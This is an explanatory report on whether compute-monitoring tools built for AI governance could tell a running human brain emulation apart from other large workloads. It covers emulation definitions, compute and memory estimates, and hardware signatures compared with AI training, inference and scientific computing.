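# Whether compute monitoring could distinguish a running brain emulation from other workloads

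## What is being looked for, and with what tools?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a copy of a particular brain as software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, work out from the scan how its cells connect and behave, and write a program that goes through the same internal steps. Nobody has done this for a human brain. If it becomes possible, governments may ban running such copies without permission, and they would then need a way to find them. One candidate is compute monitoring, the methods that governments, cloud companies and chip makers could use to keep track of large computing jobs. People developed these methods with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, not brain emulation.

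### Emulation and simulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the usual definitions of simulation and emulation. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce those results, at some suitable level of description.

They also give a stricter version. Take a system whose state x changes at each step by a rule f, given inputs I, and which produces outputs O through a function g:

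x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rule F, simulates this one if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the original only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model of a brain probably cannot meet the strict test, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and tiny initial differences then grow until the model and the brain diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model does something the brain might have done.

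Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, kept the distinction and illustrated it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. They also set minimum requirements for using the terms, though a model can meet them and still be a poor likeness. A "whole brain" model must include at least 90% of the neurons in the real brain, and a "minimal brain emulation" must reach a certain standard on matters such as the accuracy of the wiring and the range of cell types.

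This definition is awkward for an enforcer because it concerns the inside of the program. Two programs could hold the same conversation even if only one of them was an emulation, so an interview would not show which one it was. Sandberg and Bostrom add two narrower terms that help specify what a ban would target. A mind emulation is detailed and correct enough to produce the phenomenological effects of a mind, and a person emulation is a mind emulation of one particular mind.

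### How far the field has got

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, its signalling cells. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that affects other neurons through junctions called synapses. One neuron may have thousands of synapses of differing strength, and the strengths change as an animal learns. A connectome is a complete wiring diagram of neurons and synapses.

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals, including the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest dense reconstruction in the mouse covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with roughly 120,000 neurons. The largest in humans is also about a cubic millimetre, and proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Recording activity in a living brain is harder still, and no team has captured more than 90% of any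 animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution.

The fruit fly shows what researchers can do with a full connectome. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes a 2024 model from the University of California, Berkeley, which used the wiring of all 140,000 or so neurons in the fly's brain. The researchers fed simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons, and the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, although they had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering. *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), by Nexithon Technologies, reports that in March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected a model of 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. The model cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its synapses. The report is a secondary source on a fund's website, so its details deserve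 some caution. Schons counts changes in synaptic wiring among the components that any viable emulation needs, and knows of no model that has all of them.

Only rough simulations exist at human scale. In 2024, a group at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of the brain's speed. The group guessed at much of the wiring and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) described a plan to train a model of the human brain on data to be collected over five years, and noted doubts about its feasibility. A model that learns to predict recordings would be only a simulation, in the sense above, unless it also reproduced the mechanisms behind them.

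In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research non-profit, reported estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of the zebrafish and the fruit fly, and a few decades for a human. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives the mid-2040s as the earliest date experts expect a human emulation if nobody builds artificial general intelligence first. Such an AI might shorten the wait to several years, but probably not to months, because slicing and scanning a brain is slow physical work.

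### Why anyone would need to find one

Someone who steals a brain scan and runs it leaves the original person unharmed and perhaps unaware. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) points out that anyone with access to the host computer could erase or alter an emulated person, and that illicit copying could be undetectable. Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) lists other possible harms, including imprisonment and murder, all of which could happen unseen inside a computer. It also holds that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one, which would make each extra copy another victim.

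Not everyone accepts that an emulation would have experiences. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has argued that consciousness may depend on the brain's hardware, for instance on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form. If so, a copy that reproduced only neurons and their connections might feel nothing. Legislators could still ban unauthorised copies as a precaution, or because the person copied had not consented, so detecting emulations could matter even if the question of experience remains unresolved.

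An emulation needs chips and electricity, while a human captive needs food and a room and may be missed by friends. If the emulation's operator gave it no link to the outside world, outsiders might be able to observe only the running computation. The original scan would leave other traces, such as a laboratory and its staff, but someone with a stolen file would need neither.

### Chips, data centres and two ways of counting

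Nearly all the relevant computing runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. A data centre is a building full of computers with these chips, sometimes tens of thousands of them. AI companies use their data centres mainly for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well on a large set of examples, and inference, which uses the finished model to answer requests.

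Engineers measure this work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers. They rate machines in FLOP/s, the number of such steps per second. FLOP is an amount and FLOP/s is a rate, like distance and speed. Schons estimates that a simple digital neuron takes one to ten million operations per second, about what a computer uses to drag a small emoji across a presentation slide with the mouse. Running the neuron for an hour would therefore take 3.6 to 36 billion operations.

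This matters because a training run ends with a final total, while an emulated person would presumably keep running for as long as the operator kept the machines on. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the rate for one human emulation at 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, meaning hardware with the power of that many Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre GPU.

### Four tools made for AI

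Policy researchers have proposed several ways to monitor large computing jobs, four of which matter here. A compute threshold is an amount of computation, or of computing capacity, above which a legal duty applies, such as reporting. A know-your-customer check requires a cloud provider to find out who is renting its machines and, in some proposals, for what purpose. Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a machine is running from signs such as power draw and memory use, without reading the customer's code or data. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into a chip or its firmware that limit, record or report how the owner uses the chip.

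All four grew out of worries about powerful AI, particularly its training. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, a law journal note on the privacy problems, defines compute governance as oversight of the resources used to train large AI models. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, also focus on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, and propose that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. They judge that providers could probably tell a large training run from inference, and add up the computing each job used, mostly with information they already have. Providers could not learn finer details, such as what data a customer trained on, without access to the customer's code and data. Identifying an emulated person would run into the same limit, because the person's identity would be a fact about the customer's data.

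### Earlier proposals to watch for emulations

A few authors have suggested monitoring computers for digital minds, mostly in a sentence or two. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report is not a source for such proposals, because the workshop behind it deliberately left out ethics and social consequences.

Bostrom and Shulman make the clearest proposal. They write that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, "including by monitoring privately owned computers", and compare the task to child protection. To reconcile this with privacy, they imagine an inspector, itself a digital mind, that has full access to the machine, reports any crime and then forgets everything else. Its source code could be public so that all parties could check how it works. They offer all this very tentatively, and the inspector depends on technology that does not yet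 exist. Because it works from inside a machine, someone would first have to know which computers to send it to, which outside monitoring could help determine.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, is the one who suggests a physical signal, energy use. He doubts that officials would do a good job of licensing, monitoring and punishing people who create emulations, citing studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. He prefers competing private agencies, which would profit from finding mistreated emulations because emulations would pay them for protection. In a footnote he considers whether an operator could escape by working in secret. He replies that creating emulations would probably take substantial resources and staff, and that the agencies would have reason to invent ways of discovering clandestine laboratories ("energy use monitoring,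 perhaps?"). He does not say what pattern of energy use would identify such a laboratory.

Other writers have stated the need without proposing a method. *Digital minds must be protected from torture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is mainly about people who might abuse digital minds, including uploaded humans, on their own computers. It suggests that fully preventing this would require intensive monitoring, but does not say how that could work. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* states that no field of digital minds governance exists yet.

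Sandberg's proposed protections for emulated people could hinder monitoring. He suggested giving them legal protection, or ownership of the hardware they run on, and said that encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant chips might help keep intruders out. The same measures would keep inspectors out if the person's captor used them, and Bostrom and Shulman concede that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, expect emulation to be fairly safe if owners can protect their computing time from thieves, and more destabilising if they cannot. An emulation running on stolen computing time would also be harder to trace, since the customer on record would be the victim of the theft.

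### Three separate questions

Detecting an emulation from its computing involves three problems, and solving one does not guarantee solving the others. Since no human emulation exists, nobody can test the answers directly. They have to be inferred from measurements of brain simulations and AI workloads.

Whether an emulation run is big enough to notice depends on how much computing it needs and how slowly its operator is willing to run it. A job that occupies a large part of a data centre shows up in bills, power contracts and chip purchases, and might cross a legal threshold, while one that fits on a few machines may do none of that.

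Many large jobs share the same data centres, so a brain emulation could stand out for its size and still pass for AI inference or a weather model. Evidence on whether monitoring could tell them apart has to come from hardware readings and from how well classifiers sort types of workload they were not trained on.

A monitor that could recognise a human-scale network of spiking neurons would flag a stolen emulation of a person and a legitimate research model alike. The Fudan model shows how hard the two could be to tell apart. Its wiring was extrapolated from an MRI scan of one researcher's own brain, so it had an identifiable human source, but the scan's resolution was a million times coarser than the width of a cell, far too coarse to make the model an emulation of that person. A finer scan run through similar software could produce one, and the difference would lie in the data that set the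 connections.

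## How much computing power would one emulated human brain need?

The computing power needed to emulate one human brain depends on how much of the brain's detail the emulation has to copy, which nobody yet knows. Published estimates therefore range over many powers of ten. All of them are calculations, and the only measurements come from simulations that leave out most of what an emulation would have to contain.

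### Estimates by level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom sorted possible emulations into eleven levels of detail, from a broad diagram of mental functions (level 1) down to quantum effects in molecules (level 11). For most levels, they estimated the computing power needed by multiplying the number of items a program would have to track by the operations needed to update each item and the number of updates per second. In an informal poll at the workshop that led to their report, attendees seemed to agree that an emulation would need the detail of levels 4 to 6.

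A spiking neural network (level 4) models each neuron as a single point that adds up incoming signals and fires when the total crosses a threshold. It tracks when each neuron fires and the current strength of each synapse. For 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10^18 (a billion billion) FLOP/s and 8,000 terabytes of memory. The FLOP/s figure seems to be a mistake, because ten operations for each of 10^15 synapses, a thousand times a second, come to 10^19.

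An electrophysiological model (level 5) also simulates the currents and voltages inside each neuron. It divides the neuron into short compartments and tracks the ion channels and ion concentrations in each one. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10^15 compartments, about 10,000 per neuron, and 10,000 updates a second, which takes 10^22 FLOP/s and 10,000 terabytes of memory. A metabolome model (level 6) also tracks the concentrations of about a hundred neurotransmitters and other small molecules in each of 10^16 compartments, which takes 10^25 FLOP/s and a million terabytes.

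These levels require very different amounts of hardware. An H100 can do about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind that brain models need. It is much faster on AI work because it has circuits for multiplying dense grids of numbers, but these can't be used for a brain's sparse, scattered connections. At 67 trillion operations a second, a level 5 model running in real time would need about 150 million H100s. One forecast put the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 at about 40 million H100-equivalents. If an emulation has to be that detailed, and nobody finds a more efficient way to compute it, an illegal one running at human speed is not a practical worry. Coarser models that a single organisation could afford would be a greater concern for enforcers.

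Experts at the workshop disagreed about the range. John Fiala, who proposed the scheme of levels, thought level 4 was the coarsest that could capture what is specific to one person, but that capturing everything ion channels and proteins contribute would probably take level 6 or finer. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others suspected early emulations would need some elements from levels 8 and 9, which include the states and positions of protein complexes.

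An emulated person would presumably also need a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s and a detailed body about a hundred trillion. Together these would add less than a thousandth to the computing power needed for even a level 4 brain.

### The 2025 calculation

Zanichelli and colleagues worked out two cases using newer counts of 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses. Both cases are clock-driven, meaning that the program updates every neuron and synapse at each time step, here a tenth of a millisecond.

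In the case they call "moderately complex", each neuron has five compartments. Each compartment follows the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how ions flowing through channels produce a spike. Each synapse follows the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which heavy use makes a synapse weaker or stronger for a short while. The cost per step is about 345 operations for a neuron and 8 for a synapse:

neurons: 86 billion × 345 × 10,000 steps = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s

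synapses: 170 trillion × 8 × 10,000 steps = 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it. One neuron needs more than forty times as much computing power as one synapse, but there are about 2,000 synapses for each neuron.

This estimate is about 700 times lower than the 2008 figure for electrophysiology, mainly because it uses five compartments per neuron instead of 10,000. It is unclear whether five are enough. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a highly detailed model might need hundreds, with computation rising in proportion. At 200 compartments per neuron, the neurons would take 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the synapses.

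The simpler case uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their inputs, slowly lose charge and fire at a threshold. Its synapses produce a response that rises and fades but doesn't change with use. Each neuron needs only 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so 86 billion of them need at most about 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The synapses again need far more. Even one operation per synapse per step requires 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so a clock-driven version of the simpler case is unlikely to need less than about a tenth of the computing power of the complex one.

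Both cases leave out neuromodulation (the action of chemicals such as dopamine, which change how whole groups of neurons respond), glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), and the long-term changes in synapses that underlie learning. An emulation built to either specification might react and even converse, but it would form no new memories. The figures also exclude the computing power needed to fit the model to brain data beforehand, which Zanichelli and colleagues considered too variable to estimate. Someone who stole a finished emulation would not need to repeat the fitting.

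### Skipping the silent synapses

In a clock-driven program, nearly all the work on synapses is wasted. Neurons in the cortex fire roughly one to five times a second, so in any tenth of a millisecond no more than about one synapse in 2,000 receives a spike. An event-driven program can leave a synapse alone until a spike reaches it, because the synapse's internal quantities fade along a known curve between spikes. When a spike arrives, the program calculates in one step how far each quantity has faded since the last spike, adds the effect of the new one and passes the result to the receiving neuron.

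A memo posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 counts about 100 operations for each such event. It is the source of the range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents for one emulation. Its detailed figures come from an appendix of rough calculations made with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so they need checking.

At one spike a second, a synapse takes 100 FLOP/s, compared with 80,000 in the clock-driven version. All 170 trillion synapses need 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The program must still update the neurons at every step, because the voltages in a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron never stop changing, and those updates still take 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The total is 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 44 times less than the clock-driven total.

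Based on the figures in Zanichelli and colleagues' data repository, event-driven synapses could lower the total for a human brain by a factor of at most about 47. Even if the synapses required no computation, the neurons would still need 2% of the original total. Zanichelli and colleagues had expected a reduction of several orders of magnitude, even in their more complex case.

The real saving would be smaller, because scattered reads and writes keep processors waiting and spikes have to travel between chips. The memo allows for a factor of 10 to 50. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the overhead of managing events could cancel the gain in large, dense networks whose neurons fire often. They also note that few GPU programs support this approach yet.

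### Why memory sets the size of the machine

A simulation that skips silent synapses does less arithmetic but needs almost as much memory. It must still store each synapse's strength, its current state and the address of the neuron it leads to, because a spike could arrive at the next step. These data have to be in the GPU's fast memory, which is 80 gigabytes in an H100, or the processor would sit idle most of the time while they loaded.

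Storing 170 trillion synapses at 16 bytes each takes 2.7 petabytes (2.7 million gigabytes), which is the combined memory of about 34,000 H100s. An emulation that can learn needs more, about 32 bytes per synapse by the memo's estimate, because each synapse must also store a record of its recent activity.

A clock-driven program is also limited by how fast it can read data. Fetching every synapse 10,000 times a second would take the full memory bandwidth of nine million H100s. Even with generous allowance for clever use of the chips' memory, the memo's estimate for a clock-driven emulation is 400,000 to a million H100s. Running an emulation in real time therefore almost requires event-driven simulation.

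Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that processors have long improved faster than memory and the links between chips. Every two years, peak processing speed has grown about threefold, the speed of reading from memory 1.6-fold, and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has about 42,400 times the processing power of a leading Japanese machine from 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

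Experiments with working simulators support this. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, on four Graphcore chips that keep all their memory beside the processor cores. The model ran 22.7 times faster than real time, a record for this standard test, and updating the neurons took less time than any other stage. Four chips were the fewest that could hold the model. With eight, the speed fell to at most 15.6 times real time, because the calculation is so light that keeping its data close together helps more than adding processors.

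Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct check on the memory estimate in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. They placed 2.53 billion synapses on each GPU of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo and ran networks on up to 1,024 GPUs. At that density, 170 trillion synapses would fill about 67,000 of Leonardo's 64-gigabyte GPUs, or about 54,000 H100s. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the largest run, but it includes the lookup tables and buffers that a count of bytes per synapse leaves out. Golosio and colleagues project that their method could handle 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a German supercomputer.

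### From memory to a number of chips

The memo reaches its range by adjusting the 2025 calculation. Adding long-term learning roughly doubles the total, to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s and 5 petabytes. Event-driven synapses cut the arithmetic by a factor of about 25. Storing most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 makes the arithmetic twice as fast and shrinks the memory to 3.5 petabytes, which fills about 40,000 H100s. The lower estimates rest on the assumption that the program can drop the weakest half to nine tenths of the synapses. That leaves about 2 petabytes in the central case, or roughly 20,000 chips, and 1 petabyte in the optimistic case, or roughly 10,000.

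Using 16-bit numbers has some experimental support, as Schöfmann and colleagues found that 16-bit synaptic strengths still gave accurate results in their patch of cortex. But the memo counts the benefit of 16-bit arithmetic twice, once by halving the number of operations and again by doubling the chip's speed. With the benefit counted once, the arithmetic in the central case would need about 10,000 H100s, not 5,000. The final range does not change, because memory still requires more chips than that.

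The memo also too quickly dismisses memory read speed as a constraint on event-driven simulation. At one spike per neuron per second, the synapses would require about 11 petabytes of data a second, which 3,600 H100s could supply under ideal conditions. The memo estimates that scattered reads reach only 10 to 30% of the ideal speed, which raises the requirement to between 12,000 and 36,000 H100s. Faster firing would raise it further.

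The dropped synapses are the largest source of doubt. Nobody has validated such pruning in a detailed brain simulation, and it fits poorly with the idea of an emulation, since synapse strengths are thought to hold much of what a person has learned. Without pruning, and with the learning records kept in 32 bits, the emulation would need 4.5 petabytes of memory, or about 56,000 H100s. That is close to the figure implied by Golosio and colleagues' runs. For a faithful emulation at the 2025 level of detail, 40,000 to 60,000 H100s looks like a better estimate than 10,000 to 20,000.

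Machines of that size exist. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the unpruned emulation with little to spare. xAI's Colossus cluster had 100,000 H100s when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote about it. The emulation would need fewer chips if each had more memory than an H100.

A machine with enough memory to hold the emulation would have spare processing time. With 20,000 H100s, each chip would spend about 11 of every 100 microseconds on neuron arithmetic. The memo infers that an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed before the chips ran out of time to exchange spikes. Running it more slowly would not by itself reduce the memory needed. At $2 per GPU-hour, 20,000 chips would cost about $40,000 an hour.

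### Matching the brain's abilities

Discussions of the brain's computing power often cite a much lower figure, 10^15 FLOP/s, which about 15 H100s can supply. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that this would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at just under 10%.

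Carlsmith asked how much computing power a machine would need to match the brain's performance by any method. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies better than any human without copying neurons. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's own internal steps, even the inefficient ones, so it could need thousands of times more computing power than a program with the same abilities.

His estimate still sets a loose lower limit. A successful emulation could do what the brain does, so it would need at least as much computing power as the least demanding program that can. But nobody knows how much that program needs, and 10^15 FLOP/s is only a judgement of what would probably be enough. An event-driven emulation would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and the gap suggests that a compressed copy might need less, if it still counted as an emulation of the person.

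### The largest simulations so far

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the nearest measured case, a run at Fudan University on 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each. It used simple leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and ran more slowly when they fired more often. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons averaged about 7 spikes a second, 78.8 seconds at 15 and 118.8 seconds at 30. The commonly quoted speed of 1/120th of real time is the slowest of these results. The fastest is the fairer comparison, since real neurons fire less often on average than at any of these rates.

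The paper's synapse counts are also inconsistent. It gives a total of 47.8 trillion, about 560 per neuron, but its averages of 1,000 inputs for each of the 17 billion neurons in the cortex and subcortex and 100 for each of the 69 billion in the cerebellum add up to only 24 trillion. The total may count each connection twice, perhaps once for each of two receptor types. Either way, the model had between a seventh and a little over a quarter of the 170 trillion synapses in the 2025 calculation.

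Lu and colleagues report that each GPU's memory limited how many neurons it could hold. An earlier preprint from the same team, Lu, Zeng and colleagues' *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), identified memory size, memory access and communication as the bottlenecks, rather than computation. The GPUs had 224 terabytes of memory in total, less than a tenth of the 2.7 petabytes that 16 bytes per synapse would require. This was enough partly because the model had fewer synapses than that figure assumes and partly because, as Golosio and colleagues point out, the program did not store information about individual synapses.

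In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the Fudan work, Wang and Aimone (2024) estimated that the run used about a tenth of the processing power of an exascale machine, which can do 10^18 FLOP/s. They concluded that modeling every synapse would take roughly the largest supercomputers that exist today. They also expected that adding learning and realistic dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's signals, might eventually make neurons require more computation than synapses. That would make event-driven simulation less useful, since it saves almost no computation on neurons, and arithmetic could then replace memory as the limit.

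A larger run, described in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), followed in September 2026. It simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program sustained 24.44 quadrillion operations a second, about 1% of the nodes' theoretical peak. A share this low would be expected if the program spent most of its time moving data rather than doing arithmetic.

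CerebroSim can save memory by regenerating synapses when spikes reach them. It draws connections at random to match averages taken from brain scans, and a random-number generator started from the same value makes the same draws every time. The program therefore needs to store only the starting values and the rules for making the draws.

An emulation of a particular person would have to store every connection between neurons, because those connections depend on the person's genes and experiences, and no short recipe would reproduce them. It would therefore need more memory, and probably more chips, than a human-scale simulation of the same size that generates its connections from a recipe.

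### The estimates side by side

Most of the estimates can be converted into the number of H100s needed for a real-time emulation by dividing the required FLOP/s by 67 trillion and the required memory by 80 gigabytes, then taking the larger result. The memo's figures already allow for faster 16-bit arithmetic.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | FLOP/s | Memory | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network (calculated) | 10^15 synapses, 1,000 steps a second | 10^18, or 10^19 with the slip corrected | 8 petabytes | 100,000 to 150,000 H100s |
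| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology (calculated) | 10,000 compartments per neuron | 10^22 | 10 petabytes | 150 million H100s |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome (calculated) | 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments | 10^25 | 1,000 petabytes | 150 billion H100s |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, simple case (lower limit inferred from their counts) | Point neurons, clock-driven, no learning | At least 1.7 × 10^18 | Not estimated | At least 25,000 H100s |
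| Zanichelli and colleagues, moderately complex case (calculated) | Five compartments per neuron, clock-driven, no long-term learning | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2.7 petabytes | 209,000 H100s for arithmetic, 400,000 to a million with memory speed |
| 2026 memo (calculated) | As above, but event-driven, with learning; weak synapses dropped at the lower end | 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 | 1 to 3.5 petabytes | 10,000 to 40,000 H100s |
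| 2026 memo, adjusted (calculated) | No synapses dropped, learning records in 32 bits | About 10^18 | 4.5 petabytes | About 56,000 H100s |
| Carlsmith (judgement) | Matches the brain's task performance by any method | 10^15 | Not estimated | About 15 H100s for arithmetic |
| Lu and colleagues (measured) | Point neurons, at most 47.8 trillion synapses, 65 to 119 times slower than real time | About 10^17 available | 0.22 petabytes available | 14,012 GPUs of 16 gigabytes |
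| Feng and colleagues (measured) | Spiking neurons, 100 trillion synapses, some regenerated on demand | 2.4 × 10^16 sustained | About 10 petabytes available, mostly slower memory | 18,432 supercomputer nodes |

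## What would an emulation look like from the hardware's side?

A cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs could be training a language model, answering its users, modelling the weather or running a brain emulation. Someone who can't read the program can't see which, but these jobs differ in how busy they keep the processors, the order in which they read memory, when they send data over the network and how much power they draw. Nobody can measure these things for a human brain emulation yet. Researchers have measured them for simulations of spiking neurons, which do much of the same work with simpler parts, so every statement below about an emulation is inferred from those measurements.

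### One cycle of a spiking simulation

Most simulators repeat the same short cycle at each small time step. Schöfmann and colleagues divide the cycle into four phases, which they timed on their test model of a square millimetre of cortex. The model has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, and each neuron fires 3.2 times a second on average. Each step covers a tenth of a millisecond. The synapses are event-driven, as they would almost certainly have to be in a real-time emulation.

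In the update phase, each processor core advances its own neurons by one step. It adds the input that has arrived, subtracts some charge for leakage and checks whether the voltage has crossed the firing threshold. The core does the same few sums for every neuron, on data stored beside it, so it can handle neurons in pairs.

In the next phase, called collocate, the cores gather the identity numbers of the neurons that have just fired into lists. The lists are short because only about 25 of the 77,169 neurons fire in each step. This work uses whole numbers, so it adds almost nothing to the FLOP count.

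The cores then send the lists to wherever the firing neurons have synapses. This communicate phase moves little data, but all the cores have to synchronise before the next phase can begin, so the faster cores wait for the slowest.

The deliver phase takes longest. A receiving core looks up the synapses of each neuron on its list, reads their strengths and delays, and adds each strength to a slot that the target neuron will read once the delay has passed. Twenty-five spikes lead to about 96,000 of these additions, scattered across memory. The chip can't do them in blocks because each one's location depends on which neuron fired. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that in their fastest set-up the busiest stream of instructions handles nearly seven times as many synapses as the average one, and the rest of the machine has to wait for it.

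At the record speed of 22.7 times real time, the whole cycle took about 4.4 microseconds. At real time, the same program would run 10,000 cycles a second. If it were scaled up to a human brain whose neurons fire once a second, each cycle would involve about 8.6 million spikes and 17 billion additions to target neurons.

An emulation would probably spend its time differently from the test model, whose neurons are single points. With the five-compartment neurons of Zanichelli and colleagues and event-driven synapses, over 90% of the arithmetic would be in the update phase. The update would then look like ordinary scientific computing, a long run of similar calculations on neatly stored data, and the scattered work of delivery would come after it. Learning would add to the scattered work, since the program would have to write new synapse strengths to memory as well as read the old ones.

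### How other large jobs use the same machines

AI training also runs in cycles, but much slower ones. Each cycle has a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of examples; a backward pass, which calculates how much each of the model's internal numbers contributed to its errors; and an optimizer update, which adjusts those numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200 GPU during training. The optimizer update stood out most, as a brief, deep dip in power. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this phase to be limited by how fast the chip can read and write memory, which leaves the arithmetic circuits underused.

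The forward and backward passes of training consist largely of multiplying dense matrices, which *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes modern GPUs as optimised to do. Training keeps a GPU's matrix circuits busy, while a brain simulation leaves them mostly idle. When many GPUs train one model, they must also pool their results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model this as a high-power calculating phase followed by a low-power communicating phase, repeating about once a second. A real-time emulation would complete roughly 10,000 of its own cycles in that second.

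Inference needs only the forward pass. The chips read a user's prompt in a short burst that draws a lot of power, then produce the answer one token at a time. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, this work has no fixed rhythm because serving software adds and removes requests at every step. They chose the size of the model's power swings themselves and tested their method on simulated traces, so their account of inference also needs checking against a real data centre.

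Scientific programs vary more. A fluid dynamics program divides space into cells and updates each cell from its neighbours. It reads memory in a regular order, and the chips swap values at the edges of their regions. An n-body program calculates the forces between particles such as stars or atoms, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each item of data. Graph analysis follows the links in a network, such as those between web pages or bank accounts. It does little arithmetic, but it reads from scattered places in memory and sends many small messages.

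Graph analysis is the workload most like a spiking simulation, because a brain's wiring is a graph and delivering a spike means following its links. Feng and colleagues, who ran the human-scale simulator CerebroSim, suggest that the simulator's methods would also suit "other irregular and graph-like workloads", including models of many interacting agents. A monitor that looked only for scattered memory access and small messages would therefore flag those jobs too.

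The table below compares the jobs. The emulation row is inferred and assumes a real-time, event-driven program on GPUs. The AI rows draw on the two power studies and on how such systems generally work. The scientific rows describe typical programs, and individual ones can differ a good deal.

| Workload | Arithmetic load | Memory access | Use of matrix circuits | Communication rhythm | Duration | Outside traffic |
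|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation (inferred) | Light for synapses, heavier for detailed neurons | Scattered, with memory nearly full | Little | Small messages, up to 10,000 exchanges a second | Open-ended | Little, unless it talks to people or controls a robot |
| AI training | Heavy | Large, regular blocks | Heavy | Large exchanges about once a second | Days to months | Training data in, saved models out |
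| AI inference | Heavy for prompts, lighter for answers | Large blocks | Heavy | No fixed rhythm | Open-ended, varying with demand | Constant requests and replies |
| Fluid dynamics | Moderate | Regular, between neighbouring cells | Little | Swaps with neighbours at every step | Hours to weeks | Little |
| N-body simulation | Heavy | Mostly regular | Little | Particle positions at every step | Hours to weeks | Little |
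| Graph analysis | Light | Scattered | Little | Many small messages in uneven bursts | Minutes to days | Varies with the source of the data |

No single feature distinguishes an emulation from every other workload. It runs with no set end, as inference does, accesses scattered parts of memory, as graph analysis does, and exchanges little data with the outside, as most scientific work does. The combination is more unusual, particularly a program that follows links through memory and runs on tens of thousands of GPUs for months.

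### What large clusters show about communication

Four chips in one box can exchange spikes quickly, but an emulation would have to send them across a building. In CerebroSim's human-scale run, one of the largest simulations, the average message was 357 bytes long, and each of the 16 processes on every node had about 19,000 others to send to. Network links reach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. Messages this small would use about 4% of a link's capacity if sent separately, so the program bundles those heading in the same direction and relays them in several hops.

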